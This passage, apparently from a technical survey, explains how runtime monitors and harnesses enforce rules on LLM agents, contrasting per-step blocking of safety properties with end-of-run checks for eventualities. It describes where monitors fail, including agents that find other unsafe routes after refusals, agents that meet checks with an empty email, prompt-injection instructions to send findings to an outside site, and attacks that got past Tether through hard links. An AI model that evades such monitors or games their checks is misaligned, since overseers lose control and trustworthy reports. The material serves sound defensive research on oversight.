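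If this is right, the harness enforced stricter rules than the score uses. An agent that makes an exploratory call before the required one satisfies the offline constraint, but the harness would block the exploratory call. This could be one reason accuracy fell for most models. It also means that the interventions at L2 and L3 aren't evidence that checking each call can enforce an eventuality.

### The score as a training reward

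Every rule has a definite verdict once a training run has finished, so eventualities can count towards the reward even though the online check can't enforce them. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 300 short tasks. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The compliance score made up half of the reward, and correctness of the answer and similarity to the reference trace made up a quarter each.

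| Test tasks | Compliance before | After | Correct before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 with patterns absent from training | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| 39 with unfamiliar tool names | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark (360) | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Before training, the model often cycled through the tools without making progress.

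The gains on new patterns and new tool names suggest that the model learned more than fixed call sequences. The study doesn't show how much the compliance score contributed, because it has no comparison run that rewards only correct answers and similarity to the reference trace. Training also made the model worse at one template, a small nested-loop task, where it solved six of seven instances before training and one afterwards.

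### Answers that match nothing the agent read

In another experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where a function or class is defined in one of 16 Python repositories. The models could list directories and open files. The checker then applied the grounding test, the deterministic atom described earlier that compares the answer with the tool results. As implemented, the test accepts evidence only from files the model opened.

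Across 1,917 sessions, no combination of model and prompt produced answers that were both correct and grounded more than 4.1% of the time. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of those answers passed the grounding test. Elkoussy and Perez interpret this as recall from training data. Their appendix reports that, with the default prompt, 52.0% of answers about the least popular group of repositories were correct, against 24.0% for the most popular group. Recall should produce the opposite pattern, since models have probably seen popular repositories more often in training, but popular repositories also tend to be harder to search, so the comparison doesn't rule recall out. An ungrounded answer need not come from memory, because the test also fails an agent that saw the right path in a directory listing and didn't open the file. A stricter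 prompt raised the share of grounded answers, though for the two larger models this was mostly through refusals, which pass because they contain nothing to check.

The rule checks each answer against earlier evidence, so it is a safety property like the refund rule. The experiment is more useful as a comparison between a deterministic test and a language model's judgement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether the trace supported each answer, and its verdict matched the grounding test's in 77.6% of sessions. But Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

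The gap comes from how rarely either method accepted an answer. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the grounding test accepted 20.9%. Two unrelated methods with these rates would agree in

0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 ≈ 75.4%

of sessions, mostly because both would reject. The observed agreement is barely higher.

Elkoussy and Perez's percentages conflict with their conclusion that the judge treats grounding as necessary but not sufficient. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers, the grounding test accepted 20.9%, and the two methods agreed on 77.6%. If both accepted a share x of the answers, both rejected 1 − 0.064 − 0.209 + x. Setting the sum of these two shares to 0.776 gives x ≈ 0.025, so about three in five of the answers the judge accepted had failed the grounding test. One likely reason is that the judge's instructions allowed evidence from any tool result, including directory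 listings.

### ContrAgent's contracts

ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, divides each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent, which together form a contract. For example, the assumption could be that the ticket system never reports an outage (G ¬outage), and the guarantee could be that whenever ticket A is opened, it is eventually closed (G(open(A) → F close(A))). A session satisfies the contract if the assumption is false or the guarantee is true.

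The monitor assigns each contract one of three values:

| Value | While the session runs | When it is over |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | the assumption has failed permanently | the assumption is false |
| FAIL | the guarantee has failed permanently, and the assumption has not | the assumption is true and the guarantee false |
| ACTIVE | neither of these | both are true |

In the support session, the contract for ticket A is ACTIVE after every event. When the session closes with the ticket still open, the value changes to FAIL. ACTIVE alone doesn't show whether an obligation is pending, because the contract is also ACTIVE before the agent opens any ticket and at the end of a session that passes.

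Under an assumption like G ¬outage, one brief outage makes the contract IDLE for the whole session, even if the ticket system worked for the remaining hour. The outage can even excuse a violation that came before it, because the final value depends only on whether the assumption holds over the complete trace. A company that wants a narrower exception can write it into the guarantee, for example as G(open(A) → F (close(A) ∨ outage)), which exempts only tickets that are open when an outage occurs.

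ContrAgent computes the value of each atom from the current event and the session's state, which includes counters such as the number of calls so far, so the order of events matters in its rules. For example, if "search" means "this event is a search" and "cite" means "this event is a citation", G(search → F cite) fails on a session that cites first and searches afterwards.

Before the final verdict, ContrAgent sends the agent a message for each pending guarantee, asking it to perform the missing action. If the agent doesn't, the contract becomes FAIL. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often agents then complete the action.

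### Four benchmarks, mostly about safety rules

Xiao and his co-author Johnna Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, which develops the open-source runtime that ContrAgent's code derives from. They therefore have a commercial interest in the results, which no independent group has yet reproduced.

The only live test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written operating procedures. In some tasks the customer requests something the procedure permits, and in others something it forbids. The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

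| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second model blocked about as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also blocked most of the permitted ones. ContrAgent's advantage over putting the procedure in the prompt grew with the length of the procedure. On tasks with ten or more constraints, agents with the procedure in the prompt completed 18% of the permitted tasks, and agents under ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%.

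The contracts did less well on recorded SOPBench sessions from 23 models. They flagged about 75% of the unsafe sessions overall, but only 54.7% of the 95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. For 19 of the models, they wrongly flagged less than 1% of safe sessions. To find the cause of the misses, Xiao and colleagues replaced the most influential atom with its true value, but detection rose by only 0.3 percentage points. They concluded that the library lacked some of the necessary rules, which means that a deterministic check can apply its rules exactly and still miss failures they don't cover.

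Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, and checked each tool call against a contract. The contract blocked a call if the call's target came from a tool's output, was absent from the user's message and wasn't among the task's legitimate targets. This reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, so a deployed system would need another source for it. A second version reduced the share to 1.7%, but it was tested on the same attacks its contracts came from.

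On R-Judge, ContrAgent's contracts detected 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records they flagged were unsafe. The five approval rules in the replay by Kekatos and colleagues had flagged 23.6% of the same unsafe records. The two studies used different rules, and ContrAgent's atoms can also match patterns in the model's text, where much of the harm in R-Judge appears.

τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark, provided the test closest to an end-of-run check. Xiao and colleagues took 4,464 recorded sessions from four models and checked them against 37 policy rules. For each task, they asked whether all four attempts reached the right final state, and whether all four also followed every rule. GPT-4.1 reached the right state every time on 52.6% of retail tasks and also kept to the rules on 46.5%. For Claude 3.7, the first figure was 59.6% and the second was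 zero.

The zero comes from one rule in the policies, which forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the sessions that reached the right state. Without it, the model's combined figure rises to 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom. Other violations were more substantial. For example, in 46% of its otherwise successful telecom sessions, o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage. A single compliance figure does not show this difference, so reports of this kind need results for each rule.

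All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current agents. None of the four benchmarks has separate results for eventualities. The four classes of temporal rule in ContrAgent's appendix are all safety properties: an approval before a refund, a file that must not change after a check, a limit on transfers, and a confirmation before sending. The results support ContrAgent as a checker of safety rules, but they don't measure how well it detects unmet obligations.

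### Smaller systems and open-source libraries

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) adapts a method from hardware testing. Its Python package, Oroboro, matches expected sequences of events while the agent runs. Oroboro's operators describe sequences of limited length, so a developer can write "the next event is a greeting" but not F notify ("notify eventually happens").

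The demonstration used a weather assistant that hands greetings to a second agent and farewells to a third. After a transfer to the greeting agent, the next two events had to be a call to say_hello and then a transfer back. The monitor found no violations in ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the greeting and farewell agents used a small Llama 3.2 model, it flagged three runs out of ten, but this difference could easily arise by chance with so few runs.

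In the failed run that the paper prints, the greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself. The monitor detected the failure because a different event occurred in place of the required transfer back. As described, the monitor advances only when another tool call arrives, so if the session had ended right after the greeting, it would not have reported the missing transfer. Checking eventualities therefore requires a separate step when the session closes.

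*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, includes unbounded eventualities. One of its 23 templates requires that every request to an external service eventually receive a response. On 15 synthetic scenarios, analysis of the complete trace scored 86.67% (13 scenarios), and local checks on individual actions scored 80.00% (12 scenarios). The paper repeats each test with three random seeds, but each method scored the same every time, so the repetitions add no information about the difference.

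Other figures in *AgentVerify* are hard to interpret. The trace analysis scored 95.33% and 78.00% on the two difficulty levels, but these percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of scenarios in groups of eight and seven. The paper describes a method that combines live and complete-trace checks, but gives no result for it. The paper's live monitor, which replaces "eventually" with a fixed number of steps, scored 6.67%, or one scenario in 15. The paper attributes the low score to violations that extended beyond that number of steps.

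*AgentVerify* also doesn't specify how its trace analysis handles a request that is still unanswered when the trace ends. The analysis uses Büchi automata, which read infinite runs, but a recorded trace is finite. If the program treats the last state as repeating forever, it will find that the response never comes. If it adds nothing after the last event, there is no infinite run to examine, and it may not report the missing response.

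Two open-source libraries do document this point. Shadow counts F as false after the last event, so a rule fails if an obligation is still open when the session ends. Users don't have to write formulas, because Shadow translates named rule types into them. For example, `must_include_text` becomes F applied to a text test, so a company could use it to require a notification in the agent's messages. Another rule type requires the session to contain a stopping reason from a permitted list.

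Director AI's *Temporal-Logic Trajectory Monitor* describes a library that reports "satisfied", "violated" or "inconclusive" while the agent runs. When the session ends, the developer calls `finalize()`, which turns any pending F or U into a violation. Without that call, an unfulfilled obligation stays inconclusive, so the harness should make the call itself, including after a crash.

Director AI's built-in eventualities include G(tool_call → F verification_passed), which requires a successful verification after every tool call. The formula doesn't link verifications to particular calls, so one successful verification at the end of the session satisfies it for all earlier calls. The documentation describes another, G(fact_claim → F evidence_retrieved), as every factual claim being "eventually grounded in evidence". An agent that retrieves evidence and then states the fact in its final answer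 fails this rule, because no retrieval follows the claim. For agents that work in that order, the rule should be G(fact_claim → O evidence_retrieved), or a version that links each claim to its own evidence.

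## What does blocking at each step guarantee?

AgentLTL and ContrAgent can both check a tool call before it executes, and several other systems rely entirely on such checks. For the refund rule, checking each step is better than checking at the end of the run because it blocks a forbidden refund before the money leaves the account. It can't prevent violations of an eventuality this way, for reasons that computer security researchers worked out long before language-model agents existed.

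### Why halting a run enforces only safety properties

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a policy.

A monitor enforces a rule if every finished trace satisfies the rule and the monitor never interferes with a run that satisfies it.

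1. Take any trace that satisfies P. The monitor lets all its events through.
2. Take any beginning of that trace. The monitor decides on each event from the events so far, so it lets this beginning through as well.
3. The agent may stop there. The beginning is then the finished trace, so it must satisfy P.
4. Every beginning of a satisfying trace therefore satisfies P. It follows that a trace that violates P has no satisfying continuation, which makes it a bad prefix. P is a safety property.

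Most agent harnesses refuse a single call and let the agent continue. The argument applies to them too, because a refusal only leaves an event out of the trace, and the monitor must allow every event in step 2.

Without the condition that the monitor must not interfere with satisfying runs, a harness could enforce the ticket rule by refusing every call that opens a ticket. No ticket would stay open, but the agent would be useless for support work. Refusing calls would still not enforce F notify, because a session with no events violates it.

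A monitor can enforce a safety property by blocking the first event that would complete a bad prefix, provided it can recognise that event in advance and prevent it. It can't enforce "Every opened ticket is closed within 24 hours" this way. The rule has bad prefixes, but it is violated when the deadline passes with a ticket still open, and the monitor can't prevent that by halting the agent.

### Which call could the harness refuse?

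In the support session, the agent never notifies the customer. At position 0 it proposes open(A). If the harness blocks the call, the trace is empty and the customer still hasn't been notified. If the harness allows it, the agent can still send the notification later. The same is true of the lookup, the second opening, the approval, the refund and the closing. None of these events violates F notify, and blocking them can't add a notification to the trace.

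The final answer is the last point at which the harness could act. If the harness blocks it, the session still has only six events and no notification. The harness could send the agent a reminder instead, but the agent may ignore it.

The version with an explicit end event, G(end → O notify), is a safety property, so a harness can enforce it by blocking the end event until a notification has occurred. This guarantees that no session is recorded as closed without a notification. An agent that stops making calls without notifying anyone still satisfies the property, because its session stays open indefinitely.

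Deadlines counted in events have a similar gap. If the rule "after a refund, notify the customer within three events" uses weak next, it is a safety property. After a refund and two unrelated calls, the harness can refuse every call except a notification. The agent then has to notify the customer before it can make any other call, but it can still stop without notifying. With strong next, stopping early would violate the rule, but the rule would no longer be a safety property.

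### AgentSpec and Agent-C

AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published in 2025, is a language for per-step rules. Each rule has a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement action. For the refund rule, the trigger would be a proposed refund, the predicate would test whether an approval is missing, and the action would reject the call.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, object that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the state of the tools, such as the owner of an order in the company's database, and that it offers no formal guarantee. Their own system, Agent-C, handles each step as follows:

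1. The model generates a tool call.
2. Agent-C reads whatever tool state the rules refer to.
3. It appends the call to the trace and asks an SMT solver, a program that tests whether a logical formula can be made true, whether some continuation would satisfy all the rules.
4. If the solver finds that one exists, the call executes. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and asks the model for another. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the model's context and the agent continues.

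With open-weight models, Agent-C can return to the point just before the tool's name and generate from there. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt.

In step 3, the solver checks whether the trace has become a bad prefix. Agent-C can therefore detect that two rules have become incompatible even when neither is false by itself, a conflict that ContrAgent's simplification can miss. If the solver finds no answer within two minutes, the call doesn't go through, so a timeout can block a legitimate call but can't let a violation pass.

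### Can Agent-C express an eventuality?

It can. The language has five temporal predicates, and three of them can require an action to happen:

| Agent-C predicate | Meaning | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Forall(refund(…), condition) | every refund meets the condition | safety |
| Before(refund, approve) | each refund has an earlier approval | safety |
| After(open(x), close(x)) | a closing of x follows each opening of x | liveness |
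| Exists(notify) | a notification occurs | liveness |
| Seq(identity, consent) | an identity check occurs, and consent follows it | liveness |

The table leaves out some of the arguments. Kamath and colleagues illustrate After with the rule that an agent that opens a file must later call the tool that closes that file.

The ticket rule is harder to express because After can compare only the inputs of the two calls, and a new ticket's number appears only in the result of create_ticket. A second problem is that a failed attempt to close the ticket would fulfil the obligation, because After can't require the closing to succeed. A company could avoid the first problem by adding a harmless tool that takes the new ticket number as its input. Kamath and colleagues added a tool of this kind to record the user's confirmations.

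Agent-C's main theorem states that every execution that ends in a state called End_safe complies with the specification. When the model responds with text instead of a tool call, Agent-C uses the solver to check whether the trace would satisfy every rule if no further calls followed. If it would, the run ends in End_safe and the user receives the text. If it wouldn't, the run ends in End_error and Agent-C withholds the text.

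Under the rule Exists(notify), the support session ends in End_error. The customer receives neither the notification nor the final answer, and the theorem doesn't apply. For an eventuality, then, Agent-C guarantees that a run with an unmet obligation is never labeled End_safe, which the harness checks at the end of the run. By a second theorem, each call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant, but "compliant" means only that some continuation satisfies the rules, which is true of every call under Exists(notify).

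Agent-C's experiments used τ-bench. "Conformance" is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and "utility" is the share in which it followed the policy and completed the task. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every row below.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
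| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Utility rose in every row, whereas AgentLTL's blocking lowered the share of correct answers for most models. The two measures differ, because a run that completes its task but breaks the policy counts as a failure in this table. Part of the gain therefore comes from preventing violations rather than from completing more tasks. AgentSpec, tested with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, had slightly higher utility (38.7%) with 79.3% conformance.

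The results are also weak evidence about eventualities. The complete specifications in the paper for τ-bench's policies all use Before, and the prompt for generating more specifications with a language model covers only Before and forbidden sequences, both of which express safety properties. The result tables also don't include the number of runs that ended in End_error.

### A guarantee that holds for any agent

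Agent-C's theorem covers one particular way of generating calls. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a more general result that holds for any agent, including a model that an attacker controls. Its example is an agent that tests a client's website for vulnerabilities. The agent may send only GET and HEAD requests, only to subdomains of example.com, and at most 10,000 of them. It may report its findings only to the operator's dashboard.

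A contract puts five conditions on each effect, such as a network request or a file access:

- the target is in scope;
- the contract allows this kind of effect;
- the contract doesn't explicitly forbid it;
- the total cost so far, including this effect, is within budget;
- any declared flow of data goes to a permitted destination.

The monitor checks each proposed effect against these conditions, given the trace so far, and executes it if all five hold. Otherwise it drops the effect. Suppose a page on the client's site contains hidden instructions for the agent to send its findings to evil.com. If the agent tries to comply, the monitor drops the request because the target is out of scope, regardless of why the agent made it.

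The soundness theorem states that, for every finite sequence of proposed effects, the sequence the monitor allows satisfies the contract. The proof goes through the proposals one at a time. The trace starts empty, and an empty trace satisfies every contract. If the monitor drops a proposal, the trace doesn't change. If it allows one, the new effect meets all five conditions, so the longer trace satisfies the contract too. David and colleagues checked this proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

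The same proof fails for eventualities. For F notify, it fails at the start because the empty trace contains no notification. For the ticket rule, the empty trace satisfies the rule, but the proof fails at the next step because allowing open(A) produces a trace that violates the rule until the agent closes the ticket. The paper explicitly excludes liveness from the theorem's scope.

Applying the theorem to a real system requires two assumptions:

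- **Every effect passes through the monitor before it executes, and a refused effect can't execute anyway.** If the agent can start a process that sends requests by another route, the theorem doesn't cover those requests.
- **The software extracts events correctly.** Each effect must appear in the trace with the right target and details, and with every flow of data that the contract is meant to control. Secrets hidden inside an otherwise permitted request are not covered.

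Where the monitor sits affects both assumptions. An operating-system hook can record which address the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the request is a GET or a POST. The example contract therefore needs a monitor where the request is still readable, such as in a wrapper around the tool. David and colleagues make whoever deploys the system responsible for meeting these assumptions, which the Lean proof doesn't establish.

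Their paper also includes the proposition that any finite trace that violates the contract has a bad prefix, meaning a beginning that also violates it. This is true of any rule, even F notify, because a trace counts as a beginning of itself. Enforcement needs the stronger fact that every violation is permanent. This follows from the definition of a contract, because an effect that fails one of the five conditions still fails it however the trace continues.

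### What does Tether's proof cover?

Event extraction is especially difficult for agents that run shell commands. A command that starts a script may read or upload any file, and the command's text may not show which. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) solves this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holding back its network requests. It records the system calls, infers actions such as "copy this file" or "upload that file", and compares them with a policy. If the policy allows all of them, Tether makes the changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise, it discards the changes and drops the requests it is still holding.

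For example, an agent may upload a public report but not a sensitive inventory. If the agent copies the inventory over the report, Tether marks the report as sensitive and refuses the same upload command it allowed before the copy.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, and the machine-checked proofs cover part of the system:

| Part of Tether | Support |
|---|---|
| The policy language: for example, adding a permissive rule can't cancel a refusal, and the order of rules doesn't matter | Lean proof |
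| Seven invariants of the policy used in the experiments: for example, secret data never enters the agent's context | Lean proof, for allowed action sequences of any finite length |
| Inference of actions from system calls | random testing and simulated attacks |
| Operating system, call tracing, file layer, network proxy, Lean compiler | assumed correct |

The invariants thus hold for the inferred actions, but they are guaranteed to hold for the computer only if the inference is correct, which is the second assumption from *Alignment Contracts*. Sistla and colleagues had an attacking model try to get around an early version of Tether on ten tasks, and 40% of its attacks succeeded. One gap was that Tether didn't track hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded, though this doesn't prove that no gaps remain.

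On recorded sessions from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 benign sessions (4.7%). An attack was in scope if Tether could capture and model every action in the session, so the 344 exclude cases where extraction was known to be incomplete. Sistla and colleagues cite Schneider's result as the reason Tether can't enforce liveness properties.

### Two definitions of "enforceable"

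Some rules are neither safety nor liveness properties, and designers of agent systems have made different choices about which checks to run online and which to run offline.

Xiao and colleagues prove that ContrAgent's online and offline verdicts agree if a contract's guarantee is a safety property. By the definition of safety, a guarantee that is false at the end must have become permanently false at some event, where an online monitor can detect it, while one that is true at the end was never permanently false. This reasoning applies only to the guarantee, since a later outage can still change the contract's value from FAIL to IDLE.

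For AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez call a constraint enforceable if it has at least one bad prefix. Safety is a stronger condition because it requires every violating trace to have a bad prefix. A rule with no bad prefix is by definition a liveness property, so the enforceable constraints include every rule that isn't a liveness property, which is a much larger class than the safety properties.

The formula G ¬a ∧ F b falls between the two definitions. Let a be deleting a ticket and b be notifying the customer:

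| What the agent does | Formula | Bad prefix | Effect of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| tries to delete a ticket | false if the deletion executes | at the deletion | prevents the deletion |
| deletes nothing, notifies the customer | true | none | none needed |
| deletes nothing, notifies nobody | false | none | misses the violation |

The first row is enough to make the formula enforceable in AgentLTL's sense. A harness that enforces it will stop every deletion but let the session in the last row finish without flagging it, as in the support session. If a company takes "enforceable" to mean "the harness prevents all violations", it may leave this rule out of its end-of-run check and never learn that customers aren't being notified.

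The formula isn't a safety property, so ContrAgent's proposition doesn't guarantee agreement. The simplest solution is to enter G ¬a and F b as separate rules, enforce the first at each step and check the second at the end. Alpern and Schneider's theorem shows that every property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part like this, although the two parts may be harder to find when the formula doesn't already join them with "and".

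### The two kinds of check compared

| | Per-step enforcement | End-of-run check |
|---|---|---|
| Properties covered | safety properties whose violations the harness can foresee and block | every LTLf formula, including eventualities |
| Time of the verdict | before each call executes | after the session, once the log is complete |
| Prevention or detection | prevents the violation | detects the violation |
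| Effect on the agent's behaviour | refusals change what the agent does next | none during the session |
| Assumptions | every effect passes through the monitor, and events are extracted correctly | the log is complete, the session is over, and events are extracted correctly |
| What remains unproved | that the agent does what it is required to do | that the next session will go the same way |

A check before execution also has less information, because the harness usually has a call's arguments but not its result. It can't determine, for example, whether an attempt to close a ticket will succeed. Agent-C's rules can use results only from earlier calls. Tether can detect many of a command's effects by first running it in isolation, but that doesn't work for a request whose effect occurs on someone else's server.

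When a harness refuses calls, the finished log records what the agent did under those refusals, so an end-of-run check evaluates the agent and the harness together. To learn how often the agent would have broken a safety rule without the harness, a company also needs a record of the refused calls.

### Research on agents concentrates on safety rules

Every alignment contract is a safety property. So are Tether's seven invariants, the four classes of temporal rule in ContrAgent's appendix, and the complete specifications that Kamath and colleagues print for τ-bench's policies. It is harder to tell how typical this is, because the field's terminology blurs the distinction between safety and liveness.

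In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. They define a "safety property" as any formula of temporal logic, so F notify counts as one. Counting safety properties in this sense wouldn't show how many rules require something to happen. Three of the review's eight main search strings contain the word "safety", and none contains "liveness" or "eventuality".

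The review describes runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules, but one whose guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Dantas and colleagues rank enforcement over whole plans among the most important open problems. Their preferred measure, the safe success rate, is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly while satisfying the property. If the property is a safety property, blocking can ensure that it is satisfied, but the agent still has to complete the task correctly.

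Dantas and colleagues discuss a τ-bench study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Agents whose calls were refused found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that the finding comes from a single unreplicated study. Agent-C's much higher utility on the same benchmark suggests that the loss of utility from blocking depends heavily on how the harness responds after a refusal.

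## Can an eventuality be enforced while the agent is running?

A harness that can only refuse calls can't make the support agent close ticket A or notify the customer, because refusals enforce only safety properties. A company can replace the eventuality with a safety property that approximates it, such as a deadline or a condition the agent must meet before it finishes. It can also let the harness hold calls back until the obligation is met, or perform the missing action itself.

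### Deadlines

With a limit of k events, the ticket rule becomes

for every ticket x: G(open(x) → F≤k close(x))

Here F≤k close(x) means that one of the next k events closes x, or the session ends before k more events happen. This rule is a safety property, like the earlier deadline with weak next.

Take k = 3. Ticket A's window in the support session covers positions 1 to 3, which contain the lookup, the opening of B and the approval. Once the approval has executed, it is too late to block anything, so the harness refuses the approval and every other call except close(A). Ticket B's window forces the same choice at position 5. If the agent complies and then resumes its plan, the session changes as follows:

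| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the deadline | open(A) | lookup | open(B) | approve | refund | close(B) | final answer | – |
| With the deadline | open(A) | lookup | open(B) | close(A) | approve | close(B) | refund | final answer |

The agent closes both tickets by the deadline, but before it issues the refund. The session never continues past a missed deadline, though the agent can still stop without closing anything. The rule may also lead it to close tickets too early.

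A very short deadline makes sense when the required action needs no preparation. Xiao and colleagues describe guarantees of the form G(trigger → X tool), which amount to k = 1. When the trigger occurs, ContrAgent prompts the agent to call the required tool next and rejects any other call. This would work for G(refund → X notify), but G(open(x) → X close(x)) would leave the agent no time to work on the ticket.

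A harness that waits until the last event of a window to refuse other calls will fail when several obligations share that window. Suppose a refund requires both a notification and an accounting entry within three events. If both are still pending with one event left, one of them will miss its deadline. When each event can fulfil only one obligation, the harness has to keep the number of obligations due within the next d events at d or fewer, for every d. A call meant to fulfil an obligation can also fail and use up the last event, so it is safer to start refusing other calls one or two events early.

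Deadlines in clock time are harder to enforce because a harness can refuse calls but can't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) separates controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, from actions it can only observe, such as a clock tick.

### Choosing k

One way to choose k is to count the events between each ticket's opening and closing in past sessions that went well, and use the 99th percentile. The harness would then interfere with about 1% of the tickets that the agent would have closed anyway. If each session has ten tickets and their delays are independent, this would affect 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% of sessions.

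A deadline rule with a larger k interferes less but also catches less. With k = 10, the window for ticket A extends past the end of the support session, so the rule holds even though the ticket stays open.

Past sessions are also an imperfect guide to setting the deadline, because the agent produced them without it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory of what guardrails for tool-using agents can guarantee, shows that when blocking changes what an agent later proposes, sessions recorded without the guardrail may not be enough to determine the trade-off between safety and useful work. A company should therefore use the recorded delays to pick a starting value, then test it with the harness switched on and look for tickets that the agent closed just before the limit and had to reopen.

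### A condition on finishing

Instead of limiting how long an obligation may stay pending, the harness can refuse to let the agent finish:

G(finish → O notify)  
G(finish → ¬∃x. (¬close(x) S open(x)))

These formulas adapt the earlier versions of the two rules, which used the end event. "Finish" is the agent's own proposal to end the session, which the harness can refuse. In the support session, this proposal is the final answer. The harness also writes an end event after a crash or an exhausted budget, and it can't refuse a crash.

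At position 6, the harness evaluates both formulas with the proposed answer appended to the trace. Ticket A is still open and no notification has been sent, so the harness withholds the answer and returns a message listing both gaps. If the agent then closes A, emails the customer and repeats its answer, the session ends at position 8 with all three company rules satisfied. The harness never withholds an answer from an agent that does everything required before finishing.

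The guarantee is that no session counts as finished with work outstanding. Whether the work gets done depends on what the agent does after the refusal:

| After the refusal, the agent | Conditions on finishing | Every ticket closed | F notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| closes A, notifies the customer and finishes | hold | true | true |
| repeats the same answer until its budget runs out | hold | false | false |
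| closes A, then crashes | hold | true | false |
| closes A unresolved, sends an empty email and finishes | hold | true | true |

The last row shows a weakness in the atoms that would also affect the original rules. A refusal makes this weakness more likely to matter, because the agent learns from the message exactly which calls will let it finish. The atom for notify could be stricter, for example by requiring the email to mention the refund.

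Some evidence suggests that agents don't always act on a refusal. On the healthcare tasks in SOPBench, ContrAgent completed 83% of the permitted tasks, compared with 90% for the agent with no procedure. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent, which was told that a call had been blocked and could have tried again but didn't. The refusals were of mid-task tool calls by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result doesn't show how often current models would fail to act on a refused final answer.

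Some obligations are impossible to meet. If the ticket system is down, an agent that must close ticket A can never finish. The harness therefore needs a limit on refusals and a defined outcome when the agent reaches it. Agent-C, for example, ends such a run in an error state and withholds the text. A customer-service company might prefer to pass the session to a person and record a handover, which changes the condition to

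G(finish → every ticket opened so far is closed or handed over)

Handover then becomes the easiest way to finish, so the company has to count handovers and check that someone deals with them.

In a conversation, the harness also has to distinguish finishing from asking a question. If it treats every message without a tool call as a final answer, the agent can't ask the customer which order the complaint is about until it has closed every ticket. A separate tool for ending the session avoids this. If a sentence in the final answer can count as the notification, the harness must check for that sentence before sending the answer to the customer.

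### Holding calls back

*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes edit automata as monitors that can replace, suppress and insert actions, instead of only refusing a call. They can enforce some liveness properties because they can suppress an action and insert it later.

Ray credits edit automata to Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, and gives the example "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". The monitor holds each payment in a buffer until the agent confirms, then releases the payment and the confirmation together. If the agent never confirms, the payment never takes place. The formula is still G(pay → F confirm), but it now applies to the events the monitor releases.

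Edit automata can enforce nearly all infinite renewal properties. A rule is an infinite renewal property if an infinite run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings do. The payment rule qualifies because each confirmation leaves nothing pending, so the run up to that point satisfies the rule and the monitor can empty its buffer. The rule for ticket A alone qualifies for the same reason.

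The rule for all tickets doesn't qualify. Consider an agent that always opens the next ticket before closing the last one:

open(1), open(2), close(1), open(3), close(2), …

An infinite run can satisfy the rule that every ticket is eventually closed even if at least one ticket is open after every event. On such a run, a monitor that holds everything back until no tickets are open never releases any events. The monitor could release each ticket's opening and closing as a pair, but that would change the order of events.

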